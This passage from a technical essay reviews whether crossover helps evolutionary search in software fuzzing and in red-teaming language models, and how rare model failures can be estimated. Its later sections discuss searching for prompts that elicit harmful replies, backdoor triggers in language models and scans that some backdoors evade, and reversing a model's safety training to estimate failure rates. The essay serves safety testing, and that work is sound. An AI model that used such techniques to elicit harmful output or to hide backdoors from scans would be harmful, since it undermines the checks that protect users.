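The gap is less clear when the programs are compared individually. Routine splicing found more bugs than late splicing in seven programs, fewer in six and the same number in twelve. FuzzBench also ranked the two versions by their median run on each program, and their average ranks were almost equal, at 1.48 and 1.52. Much of the difference in the totals comes from unusual runs. In the XML library libxml2, for example, each of the 15 runs with late splicing found two bugs. Most runs with routine splicing also found two, but one found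 ten.

That one run matters to a tester looking for rare failures, but a single lucky run is weak evidence. FuzzBench labels the report preliminary. Both versions also use splicing, so the comparison can show the effect of splicing more or less often, but not what happens without it.

### Fuzzing with splicing switched off

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Mutators in Mutation-based Protocol Fuzzing*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues switched off splicing in AFLNet, a version of AFL for programs that exchange messages over a network. They tested 13 such programs for 24 hours at a time, five times with splicing and five times without, and counted the branches each version reached. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point.

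None of the 13 differences was statistically significant, but with five runs per version, only a large or very consistent difference could have been. Average coverage was higher with splicing on ten of the programs and lower on three, and the mean gain was about 1%. If splicing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Splicing probably helped slightly or not at all.

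Zhang and colleagues looked at individual code branches to see where splicing mattered. In the mail server Exim, the fuzzer reached the code that handles invalid email addresses in 80% of runs with splicing and in none without it. In TinyDTLS, which sets up encrypted connections, spliced messages often failed the first checks, while the fuzzer without splicing reached all the code behind them. Splicing makes large, careless changes to an input, which help trigger error handling but make it harder to pass a series of strict checks.

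They then chose mutations to suit each program, added two more programs, and counted bugs over five runs on each.

| Version | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Original AFLNet, with splicing | 8 |
| Chosen mutations, no splicing | 12 |
| Chosen mutations, with splicing | 15 |

Of the two tuned versions, the one with splicing found four bugs that the one without it missed, and the one without splicing found one bug that the other missed. Four of these five bugs are weak evidence, because the version that found the bug did so in only one run of five. The exception is a bug in IPPsample, a program for printing over a network. Both versions with splicing found it in all five runs each, and the version without splicing never found it. If splicing made no difference, 15 runs would split this way by chance about once in 3,000 times, so the result is hard to dismiss even though this is one bug picked out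 of 16.

Three of the other bugs that only splicing found were in TinyDTLS, where it had seemed to do harm. With the chosen mutations, splicing also raised average coverage there from 562 branches to 588. So whether an operator helps in testing a program can depend on which other operators are running. In *An Empirical Examination of Fuzzer Mutator Performance*, Kukucka, Pina and colleagues (2024) used more than 12.5 years of processor time and similarly found that disabling certain operators in AFL++ let it find more bugs, and find them faster.

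### Cutting in the right place

*Crossover in Parametric Fuzzing* (Hough and Bell, 2024) reports the cleanest experiment on crossover in software testing. Its fuzzer, Zeugma, evolves a list of bytes that a second program, the generator, reads as instructions for building a valid input such as an XML document. One byte might determine an element's name, and the next whether it contains other elements.

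The meaning of a byte depends on the ones before it, so an arbitrary cut can scramble everything that follows. Hough and Bell give an example with these two parents:

- `<a><b>x</b><c></c></a>`
- `<d><e><f>y</f></e></d>`

Joining the first half of one byte list to the second half of the other produces `<a><b>Z</b><L></L></a>`. Nothing recognisable from the second parent survives, because a byte that used to mean "this element has children" is now read as the name L.

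Their alternative, linked crossover, records which part of the generator read each byte. It then swaps only stretches of bytes that the same part of the generator read in both parents. From the same two parents, it can make `<a><e><f>y</f></e><c></c></a>`, in which a whole element has moved from one parent into the other.

Hough and Bell crossed 1,000 pairs of inputs for each of seven Java programs to measure how much of the parents' behaviour the children kept. They ignored branches that most random inputs reach. With linked crossover, the typical child reached 50% to 92% of the branches that either parent had reached, depending on the program, compared with 10% to 50% with one arbitrary cut.

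They then ran four versions of Zeugma that differed only in crossover, 20 times each on every program. The table gives the median number of branches reached after three hours.

| Program | Input | Mutation only | One random cut | Two random cuts | Linked crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | XML | 911 | 909.5 | 910 | 911.5 |
| Maven | XML | 1,138 | 1,138 | 1,134 | 1,138 |
| Tomcat | XML | 345 | 344 | 341.5 | 345 |
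| BCEL | Java classes | 1,927 | 1,917 | 1,915 | 1,959 |
| Closure | JavaScript | 12,251 | 12,153.5 | 12,038 | 12,709 |
| Nashorn | JavaScript | 7,411 | 7,369.5 | 7,310 | 7,654 |
| Rhino | JavaScript | 3,551.5 | 3,572.5 | 3,549 | 3,703 |

Linked crossover significantly beat mutation alone on the last four programs, by 2% to 4%. On the XML programs, every version soon ran out of new code to reach. Crossover with two random cuts had a lower median than mutation alone on all seven programs. The differences are small, but they suggest that crossover with badly placed cuts works less well than mutation alone.

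In Nashorn, linked crossover led by 31% after five minutes but by only 3% after three hours. It mostly sped up the search there, as recombination did in the biological simulations for populations whose fitness was still rising.

Finding bugs is the harder test, and Hough and Bell found no significant difference between linked crossover and mutation alone for any of the 12 bugs found. The difference came close to significance for one bug in Nashorn. Linked crossover found it in 10 of 20 three-hour runs, mutation alone and crossover with two random cuts each found it once, and crossover with one cut never did. An exact test of 10 against 1 gives a p-value of about 0.003, but Hough and Bell required 0.0018 because they were making 28 comparisons per bug. This was also the widest gap among the 12 bugs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, it is what we should expect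 if crossover helps with rare failures, and more runs could show whether the difference is real.

These experiments gave every version the same amount of time rather than the same number of evaluations. This is fair for someone paying for computer time, and it penalizes linked crossover for its extra computation. That extra computation would hardly matter when each evaluation is slow, as with a driving simulation or a call to a large language model.

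### Unit tests and programs written by language models

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually by calling its functions and examining the results. EvoSuite evolves such tests for Java. *On the Usefulness of Crossover in Search-Based Test Case Generation* studied how crossover in EvoSuite affects how much code the tests cover. The effect varied between open-source and industrial programs, and crossover did not necessarily help, especially on some of the industrial ones. *Hybrid Multi-level Crossover for Unit Test Case Generation* (2021) proposes a finer operator that also recombines the text and numbers passed to matching functions. It compares this operator with EvoSuite's usual crossover, so it doesn't show whether using crossover is better than using none.

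Newer tools use a language model to combine parents. *ELFuzz* (2025) evolves the fuzzers themselves, as small programs that generate test inputs. Splicing is its only operator that uses more than one parent. Removing it made almost no difference to coverage on four of the seven programs tested, but reduced coverage by up to 26.2% on the other three (SQLite, cvc5 and librsvg). Removing either of the other two model-driven operators generally reduced coverage less on those three. This is better evidence for combining parents than most of the red-teaming ablations offer. Each operator involves a language model rewriting code, so the loss from removing splicing is harder to attribute to rewriting alone.

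*EvoOtter* (2026) writes tests that reproduce a reported bug, and uses crossover to merge candidate tests in two rounds. With one of its three ways of selecting candidates, removing crossover lowered performance by more than 10% on both benchmarks. As in red-teaming, part of the benefit may come from the model rewriting the tests rather than from combining them. A fairer comparison would replace the two crossover rounds with two rounds in which the model rewrites one test at a time.

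### Do scenarios and files have cleaner modules than prompts?

Traffic scenes and file formats have clearer boundaries than prompts, which have sentences but nothing to mark which phrases depend on each other. In a traffic scene, the numbers that describe one vehicle belong together, and a designer can keep them next to each other. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) represents a ship's route as a list of waypoints with coordinates and lets crossover cut only between waypoints, because splitting one could move it too far. File formats have fields and nested elements, which a program can often locate automatically, as linked crossover does. *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing* found that Zeugma and other structure-aware fuzzers consistently reduced the destructive effect of small byte changes on structured inputs.

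However, parts with clear boundaries can still depend on each other. Suppose one scene has a car travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead who steps out after three seconds. In another, the car travels at 20 metres per second and the pedestrian, 100 metres ahead, steps out after five. Both scenes are close to a collision. If they exchange only the speed of the car, the car in one child passes the pedestrian a second and a half before they step out, and the car in the other is still 50 metres away when they do. Crossover cut only at the boundaries between parts, but it removed the danger from both scenes because the danger depended on the car reaching the pedestrian just as they stepped out.

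A different encoding can remove much of this interaction. If the genotype specifies how many seconds before the car arrives the pedestrian steps out, a child scenario can inherit the car's speed from one parent and the pedestrian from the other and still be dangerous. Designers of driving tests can choose such an encoding because they know roughly how crashes happen. For prompts, nobody yet knows which quantities would serve the same purpose.

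## How rare a failure can evolutionary search find?

A good encoding helps a search only if candidates closer to failing get higher scores. An evolutionary algorithm may then find a one-in-a-million failure in a few hundred evaluations or fewer. Without such scores, it needs about a million evaluations, which is no better than random testing.

### Random sampling as the baseline

If a fraction p of all inputs makes a system fail, random sampling takes 1/p evaluations on average to find the first failure. The actual number varies a lot, and a 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires about 3/p evaluations. For p = 10⁻⁶, these figures are one million and three million. At 13.5 seconds per simulation, as in the CORTEX-AVD driving experiment, a million evaluations would take 156 days.

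If an input triggers a failure only some of the time, p is the chance that one random input, tested once, triggers it. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 can trigger a failure, and the failure appears in 1% of replies to such a prompt, p is 10⁻⁶.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than finding one failure. Estimating a failure rate p with a standard error of 10% of p requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of samples needed to check that a model is right 99.999% of the time "prohibitively large". By the 100/p rule, that number would be about ten million.

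### A needle in a haystack

Suppose a genotype has 20 binary sites and the system fails only when all of them are 1, which is one genotype in 1,048,576. If fitness is the number of 1s, a hill climber that flips one random site at a time needs about 59 evaluations to find it from a typical random start.

Now suppose the all-1s string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Computer scientists call this landscape a needle in a haystack. As *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains, testing a string almost always returns 0, which gives no clue to where the needle is. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, all search methods that never repeat a string do equally well on average.

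Mutation does worse than random sampling here because it repeats strings. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a proof that the simplest mutation-only algorithm takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ evaluations for n sites, compared with 2ⁿ for random sampling. The difference arises because standard mutation makes about 37% of children exact copies of their parent.

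Crossover can't help either, because all the candidates have the same score. Selection therefore picks parents at random, and a child of two random strings is another random string. As the population becomes more alike by chance, crossover also starts to repeat strings the search has already tested.

Many real scores fall between these extremes. Suppose the 20 sites form two blocks of ten, and the score rises whenever a block is complete. A search that rewrites one random block at a time needs about 3,100 evaluations. Each block still takes about 1,000 random tries to complete, but the search can complete them one after the other instead of both at once. The A-and-B example depended on the score rewarding each part for the same reason.

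### Which AI failures give partial credit

A search for crashes can usually score near misses, for instance by time to collision. A search for toxic answers can also score partial failures, since a mildly rude answer scores higher than a polite one. But if a model refuses almost every request in the same polite words, nearly all the scores will be close to zero, and the search will have little information about which requests are closer to causing a failure.

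Even when a failure is yes-or-no, a tester can sometimes score prompts by their chance of causing it. Two prompts may both draw refusals when tested once, although one has a 1 in 100 chance of eliciting a harmful reply and the other has a 1 in a million chance. Jones and colleagues point out that a tester who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of one specific harmful reply in a single pass. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 100, on average, to get a harmful one from the first prompt.

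A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and part of the phrase may have no effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example, Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of that length. If each correct token raised the score by itself, a search could find the phrase in 450,000 evaluations by trying every token in each position. But if only the full phrase has any effect, neither evolution nor random sampling has a realistic chance of finding it.

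Sampling from a backdoored model without a prompt doesn't help much either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 such samples was related to the backdoor's subject, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

Examining the model itself may be a better way to find triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model. The scan identified at least one exact trigger token in each of the 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models, but some backdoors designed with the scan in mind defeated it.

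### Misleading scores

A score can also lead the search away from the failure. Suppose the all-1s string is still the only failure, but every other string scores one point for each 0. Selection then drives the population to all 0s. Crossing two all-0s strings only produces more all-0s strings, so standard mutation has to flip all 20 letters at once, which takes about 10²⁶ evaluations on average. Random sampling ignores the score and still takes about a million evaluations.

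Something similar could happen if a tester looks for calm, helpful instructions for a crime but scores the replies by toxicity. The search would favor prompts that draw insults and would discard early the prompts that draw polite but dangerous answers.

Testers can limit this risk by spending half their evaluations on random inputs. The search then takes, on average, at most about twice as long as random sampling to find a failure, however misleading the score is.

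### Lucky scores

Because a language model's answers vary, a search that tests each prompt only once, as ToxSearch does, tends to select lucky prompts.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of causing a failure and the other ten each have a 50% chance. Testing each prompt once produces about ten failures from the weak prompts and five from the strong ones, so about two-thirds of the prompts that seem successful are weak. The failures are real, so a tester who needs only one example can stop there. But a search that breeds from these prompts will use mostly weak parents.

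Testing those 15 prompts five more times each takes 75 evaluations. If the tester keeps the prompts that cause a failure at least twice, about four strong prompts and almost no weak ones will remain. Testing all 1,000 prompts five times each would find about eight of the ten strong prompts, but would take 5,000 evaluations instead of 1,075. Re-testing only the prompts that caused a failure in the first test misses the strong prompts that didn't cause one then.

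*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports this problem in an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models that write code. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs, and the best design after re-testing didn't come from the search run with the highest original score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate. At five runs each, a budget of 2,000 evaluations covers only 400 candidates, and halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

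Recombination may make a search less sensitive to luck. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2015) compared a mutation-only algorithm with the compact genetic algorithm on the additive landscape where fitness is the number of 1s, with random noise added to every score. Each comparison between two strings shifts the compact algorithm's stored frequencies only slightly, so no single lucky score has much influence.

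Under strong enough noise, the number of evaluations provably grows faster than any power of the string length n for the mutation-only algorithm, but not for the compact one. For strings of 100 letters, the proof for the mutation-only algorithm assumes noise with a standard deviation of at least 1,000, while the true scores range from 0 to 100. At that noise level, the proven upper bound for the compact algorithm is roughly 10¹⁶ evaluations, ignoring constants. The experiments are more relevant to testers. With milder noise, the compact algorithm was about ten times faster than a hill climber that re-tested every candidate to average out the noise.

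Re-testing can even be harmful. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that some simple mutation-only algorithms do much better if they keep each candidate's first score. If the algorithm re-scores the parent every round, a good parent eventually gets an unlucky score and a worse child replaces it. Keeping a wrong score does less damage there, because a candidate that truly deserves the score is usually only a few mutations away. This may not hold for language models, where one lucky score could be higher than any prompt's true average. A search that never re-tested that prompt might keep it indefinitely.

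### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version called subset simulation to estimate how often engineered structures fail. According to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), it needs only information about how a system's inputs lead to outputs.

Eshra and colleagues use it to test language models.

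1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the replies. Set a threshold that the best 100 reach.
2. Make small random changes to copies of those 100 until there are 1,000 prompts again, 900 of them new. If a change takes a prompt below the threshold, keep the previous version instead.
3. Set a higher threshold that the best 100 of these reach, and repeat until the threshold is the failure itself.

A random prompt has a 0.1 probability of passing the first threshold, and a prompt that has passed one threshold has the same probability of passing the next. A failure that requires passing six thresholds therefore has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The search uses 1,000 evaluations for the first threshold and 900 for each of the other five, or 5,500 in total. If the samples at each threshold were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%, and random sampling would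 need about 18 million evaluations to match it. In practice, the error is larger because many of the prompts are closely related.

Subset simulation is very similar to an evolutionary search with mutation and no crossover. The main difference is that it also rejects some changes that would make a prompt less typical. This keeps the surviving prompts a roughly fair sample of the random prompts that would pass the threshold, so their numbers can be used to calculate a probability.

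In one test, Eshra and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced more than 20,000 tokens in response to a short string of random tokens. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. Each of the first three contributed a factor of 0.1 to the estimate, and 33.5% of the samples in the last group reached 20,000. The estimate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and took 3,700 evaluations. In four setups with other models, the average estimates agreed with those from random sampling. No run used more than four thresholds, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

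Splitting also depends on partial credit. If all 1,000 first scores are zero, no threshold can separate the best 100 from the rest.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show how much the choice of score matters. They fix the prompt and apply splitting to partly written answers, copying the promising ones and dropping some of the others. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and about one continuation in 81,000 was toxic. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. Random sampling with that budget would find no toxic continuation about 84% of the time.

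Liu and colleagues found no toxic ending in 91% of runs when they grouped the partial stories at random. Grouping them by how toxic the text was so far led 94% of runs to a toxic ending, but the estimated rate varied so much that random sampling would have needed only 38% as many samples for the same precision. The first few words of a story often contain nothing toxic, even if the story becomes toxic later. The best version grouped the stories by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later, and was about twice as efficient as random sampling.

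### Estimates from smaller samples

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce a less safe version, sample its replies and weight each one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the less safe model).

If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100 in the less safe model and 1 in a million in the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

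The less safe model has to produce every common kind of failure. If it rarely produces one kind, the weights for that kind become extremely large and the estimate can collapse, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in less safe versions of a model and extrapolate to the safe one. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* does this by mixing a model with a less safe one. A comment on the post points out that the extrapolation could miss some failures. If the original model's insults include both "numbskull" and "buffoon", but only "numbskull" is more common in the less safe model, the extrapolation would miss the "buffoon" insults and greatly underestimate the total rate of insults.

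*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) creates its less safe versions of a model by reversing the effect of safety training. It then uses the token probabilities of the failures in a single batch to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the training is restored. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies and an unlabelled scan, the method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

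Jones and colleagues extrapolate over the number of prompts instead. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the best in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by one-third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line continues, −ln p falls by one-third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, which gives 4.6% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the best in 100,000.

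Such a forecast can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Choices based on the forecast were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the choices were correct 79% of the time.

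*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* argues that no forecaster can predict rare scores if common inputs carry little information about them, so it proposes training the model to be more predictable. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 without making the model less safe.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests models under the conditions closest to ordinary use. It takes real past conversations, has the new model write the next reply and counts the failures. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the estimated failure rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, but the method can't reliably detect behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

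| Method | What it samples | What the tester needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | A graded score | About 1 in 3,000 from 3,700 evaluations |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Replies to one prompt | A less safe version of the model | About 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples |
| Reversed safety training (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Replies | The model before and after training | Down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled replies |
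| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts | Elicitation probabilities | Forecasts for 100 times as many prompts as tested |
| Replayed conversations (OpenAI) | Real conversations | Records of past use | Down to about 1 in 200,000 |

Most of these methods still require samples that fail or come close to failing. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't require such samples, because there may be too many possible inputs to search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried one that works somewhat like recombination. It runs a small model on many random inputs, splits the internal activity from each run into two parts, and joins every first part to every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs, and some of them may produce the rare output even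 if none of the runs did.

As with independent genes, the method assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the method overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs. Methods that searched for inputs often found none that produced the rarest outputs, and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had ranked those searches higher, but only after adjusting every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the internal activity, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average than those from recombined activity, but varied more.

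### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Evolutionary search explores. If 300 of 2,000 evolved prompts cause a failure, the 15% failure rate applies to prompts that the search selected for causing failures. A longer search might give 40% on the same model. The rate among ordinary prompts could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. As Jones and colleagues note, optimization can find failures that are too rare to occur in practice.

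Importance sampling corrects for this kind of bias by weighting each sample, but calculating the weights requires knowing how likely the search was to produce each prompt. For an evolved prompt, that probability depends on every earlier score, choice of parents and mutation in the run, so it is practically impossible to calculate.

Even a correctly estimated rate applies only to the kind of input sampled. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the random prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100.

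A failure found by evolutionary search can still help testers estimate how often a model fails in real use. Suppose a search finds that the model fails on a particular kind of request. Testers can count how often such requests appear in records of real use and test a random sample of them. If they make up one conversation in 50,000 and the model fails on 20% of them, they cause about four failures per million conversations. The total failure rate is at least that high, since the model may also fail on other kinds of request.

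An evolutionary search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate, because it may have followed a misleading score or started in the wrong place. But after three million random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of input is below one in a million.

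## How can one tell whether crossover will help a given search?

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict from a fitness landscape whether crossover will help. A tester who already has some successful inputs can get an early indication by swapping parts between them, which takes a few hundred evaluations. To get a firm answer, the tester has to run the search many times with and without crossover, and include a control that shows whether the second parent matters.

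### Predictions from the landscape

In *Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, Misevic, Kouyos and Bonhoeffer (2009) tested seven measures that might indicate when evolution favours sex, using six-site genotypes on smooth, random and NK landscapes. An asexual population first evolved on each landscape for 2,500 generations. Then half of its members began to recombine with each other, and 250 generations later they checked whether the recombining individuals had become more common. Half of the landscapes of each type favoured sex, so guessing would be right half the time.

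Six of the seven measures were highly accurate on the smooth landscapes, but most were much less accurate on the other landscapes. Combining the measures didn't help. One of the two that stayed most accurate uses only the genotypes, not their fitness.

1. Find the most common letter at each site. Together these letters form the consensus genotype.
2. Count how many sites each individual has that differ from the consensus, and calculate the variance of these counts.
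3. Calculate the same variance for a population with the same letters at each site, but combined at random.
4. Subtract the first variance from the second. A positive result predicts that sex will spread.

Suppose 40% of a population is 1000, 40% is 0100 and 20% is 0000. The consensus is 0000, and the variance in the number of mutations per individual is 0.16. Randomly recombining the population raises the variance to 0.48, because some individuals now have both mutations and more have neither. This change of +0.32 favours crossover. If 40% is 1100 and 60% is 0000 instead, the variance falls from 0.96 to 0.48, which counts against crossover. The change in variance is another way to detect linkage disequilibrium, and it is positive when mutations tend to be in different individuals.

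Even this measure was often wrong on complex landscapes. All seven measures did worse in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 than in infinite ones, probably because selection for or against sex was so weak that chance mostly decided the outcome. Sites with no effect on fitness also made this measure biased and less accurate. This is a problem for AI testing because many details of a prompt or traffic scene probably have no effect on the score.

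These populations had also stopped adapting before recombination began, whereas a search for failures is usually still improving. Misevic and colleagues ran preliminary simulations of adapting populations, and the predictions were not substantially better.

Other measures describe how rugged a landscape is. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, takes pairs of prompts at a given distance in meaning and calculates half the average squared difference between their scores. If this number rises with distance, similar prompts tend to have similar scores. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) uses six measures of ruggedness and neutrality (mutations leaving the score unchanged). These measures can show whether it makes sense to search by small changes, but that matters for mutation at least as much as for crossover.

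Terry Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), proposes measuring how closely fitness tracks the distance to the best genotype, and reports that this was a "remarkably reliable" guide to how hard many problems were for a genetic algorithm. But a tester can't measure the distance to a failure that nobody has found, and a problem easy for a genetic algorithm may be just as easy for a hill climber.

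### Swapping blocks between successful inputs

A more direct check is to try the crossover on a small scale.

1. Collect high-scoring inputs from several separate runs, so that they aren't all close relatives. Test each one again to remove lucky scores.
2. Divide them into blocks that seem likely to work as units, such as the numbers for one vehicle or the sentences of a prompt.
3. Pair inputs with similar scores, and swap one block at a time between them. Skip blocks that are the same in both.
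4. Record how often a child scores at least as high as its better parent.
5. Repeat the swaps with blocks from random inputs.

If the blocks contribute independently and their scores add, the two children's scores have the same total as their parents', as in the earlier two-module example. On the valley landscape, a cut between the two interacting sites lowered the total from 25 to 15.

Independence also gives a benchmark for step 4. If two parents have equal scores, any advantage one has in the swapped block must be balanced by an advantage the other has elsewhere. One of the two children gets both advantages, so at least half of all children should match or beat their parents. A share far below half means that the blocks interact or the cuts are in the wrong places.

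Step 5 shows whether blocks from successful inputs are better than random ones. Suppose 30% of children score at least as high as their parent when given a block from another successful input, compared with 15% when given a random block. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 120 swaps of each kind, or 240 evaluations plus the re-tests.

The average score of the children is a poor substitute for this share. Misevic and colleagues tested seven measures, including the change in average fitness after recombination. That change did no better than guessing, even on the smooth landscapes, and was typically negative whether or not sex later spread. Recording how often a child clearly beats both parents is also worthwhile.

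*EvoOtter* uses crossover to search for tests that reproduce software bugs. On one benchmark, crossover turned about 12% of candidates into successful tests under two of the three selection methods, and 6% under the third. Some of these successes may again be due to the model's rewriting alone.

The check covers only the inputs used, and the advantage of recombination can change as a search proceeds. Repeating the check with inputs from early and late in a run would show whether crossover is worth using throughout.

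### Crossing a parent with a random partner

In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, Terry Jones (1995) introduced a control for the whole search, which he called the "headless chicken" test. It uses the same crossover operator but replaces one of the two selected parents with a randomly generated candidate. The child still changes a lot, but it can inherit useful parts from only one parent. If the search does as well with random partners as with selected ones, its gains come from large changes and don't depend on combining useful parts from different lineages.

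For example, crossing 1100 with 0011 at the midpoint always produces one 1111 child. If 1100 has a random partner instead, the chance of getting 1111 is one in four, because the partner's last two letters have to be 11. Here the random-partner control isn't much worse than real crossover. If each half had ten letters, the control's chance would be one in 1,024, and real crossover would be much better.

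Random partners have sometimes done surprisingly well. *Subtree Crossover* (Angeline, 1997) tested two versions of the random-partner control in genetic programming, where candidates are small programs and crossover swaps branches between them. Both did at least as well as ordinary crossover. *The Recombination Operator, its Correlation to the Fitness Landscape and Search Performance* (Hornby, 1996) used the control on simple artificial landscapes, with 100 runs for each setting. One crossover operator that seemed well suited to its landscape did worse than moving at random.

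In *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), crossover with real partners did better than crossover with random networks of the same size as the parents they replaced. The comparison covered two tasks on which crossover had already proved useful, so it was a good test of why crossover helped there, but it gives little evidence of how often crossover helps.

The random-partner control can unfairly favor real crossover, because a random partner usually moves the child further from its selected parent than a real partner does. Suppose two parents differ at 10 of 100 binary sites. A child that takes each site from either parent at random differs from each parent at five sites on average. With a random partner, it differs from its selected parent at about 25. Real crossover might then win only because it makes smaller changes. A fairer control would limit how much random material the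 child receives, so that both kinds of children are about equally far from their parents.

Real crossover could also beat crossover with a random partner for reasons other than combining good parts. Adam Prügel-Bennett identifies five ways a population might help a search. One is combining building blocks from different solutions, and another is that crossover focuses the search. A child keeps everything its parents share, so crossover changes only the parts that still vary within the population. Crossover with a random partner also changes parts that have stopped varying.

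When the search evolves prompts, the control replaces the second parent with an unrelated prompt. This replacement should be similar in length and style to the real parents. It should also come from outside the current population, because selection has already improved the prompts inside it.

### An experiment with four arms

A full experiment needs four versions of the search, or arms.

| Arm | How it makes new candidates | What follows if crossover with mutation does no better |
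|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws a new input each time | The evolutionary search isn't worth running |
| Mutation only | Changes one selected parent | Crossover isn't worth adding |
| Random-partner crossover with mutation | Crosses a selected parent with a random input, then mutates the child | The second parent contributes nothing useful |
| Crossover with mutation | Crosses two selected parents, then mutates the child | – |

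Every arm should get the same number of evaluations, and the three evolutionary arms should share the same starting inputs and scoring.

The mutation-only arm has to be strong. *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* (Juels and Wattenberg) found that simple hill climbers matched or beat published genetic algorithms on two problems. The tester should therefore put as much effort into tuning the mutation rate and population size for this arm as for the crossover arm, using different failures from those in the experiment.

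*Hybrid Multi-level Crossover for Unit Test Case Generation* gave its two crossover operators equal running time rather than equal numbers of evaluations, because one needed more computation. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, prefer to count evaluations, since running time depends on the machine and the quality of the code. Running time is still worth recording, especially if a language model generates the offspring.

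Fuzzing research shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. In their own experiments on one program, a single run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs, while a single run of AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found about 800. But over 30 runs each, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

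The starting files and the length of the runs also affected the results. On the same program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file. When it started from a small set of real files, it found only 24, and AFL found 23. In another comparison, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours but behind after 24. An experiment on crossover should therefore use several sets of starting inputs and report results at several points in the run.

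### What to count

The main outcome should be the number of evaluations needed to find the first failure. Hansen and colleagues argue for measuring the time to reach a fixed target because it supports statements such as "three times faster". The best scores after a fixed number of evaluations are harder to compare, since nobody knows how much more difficult it is to reach 0.8 than 0.4.

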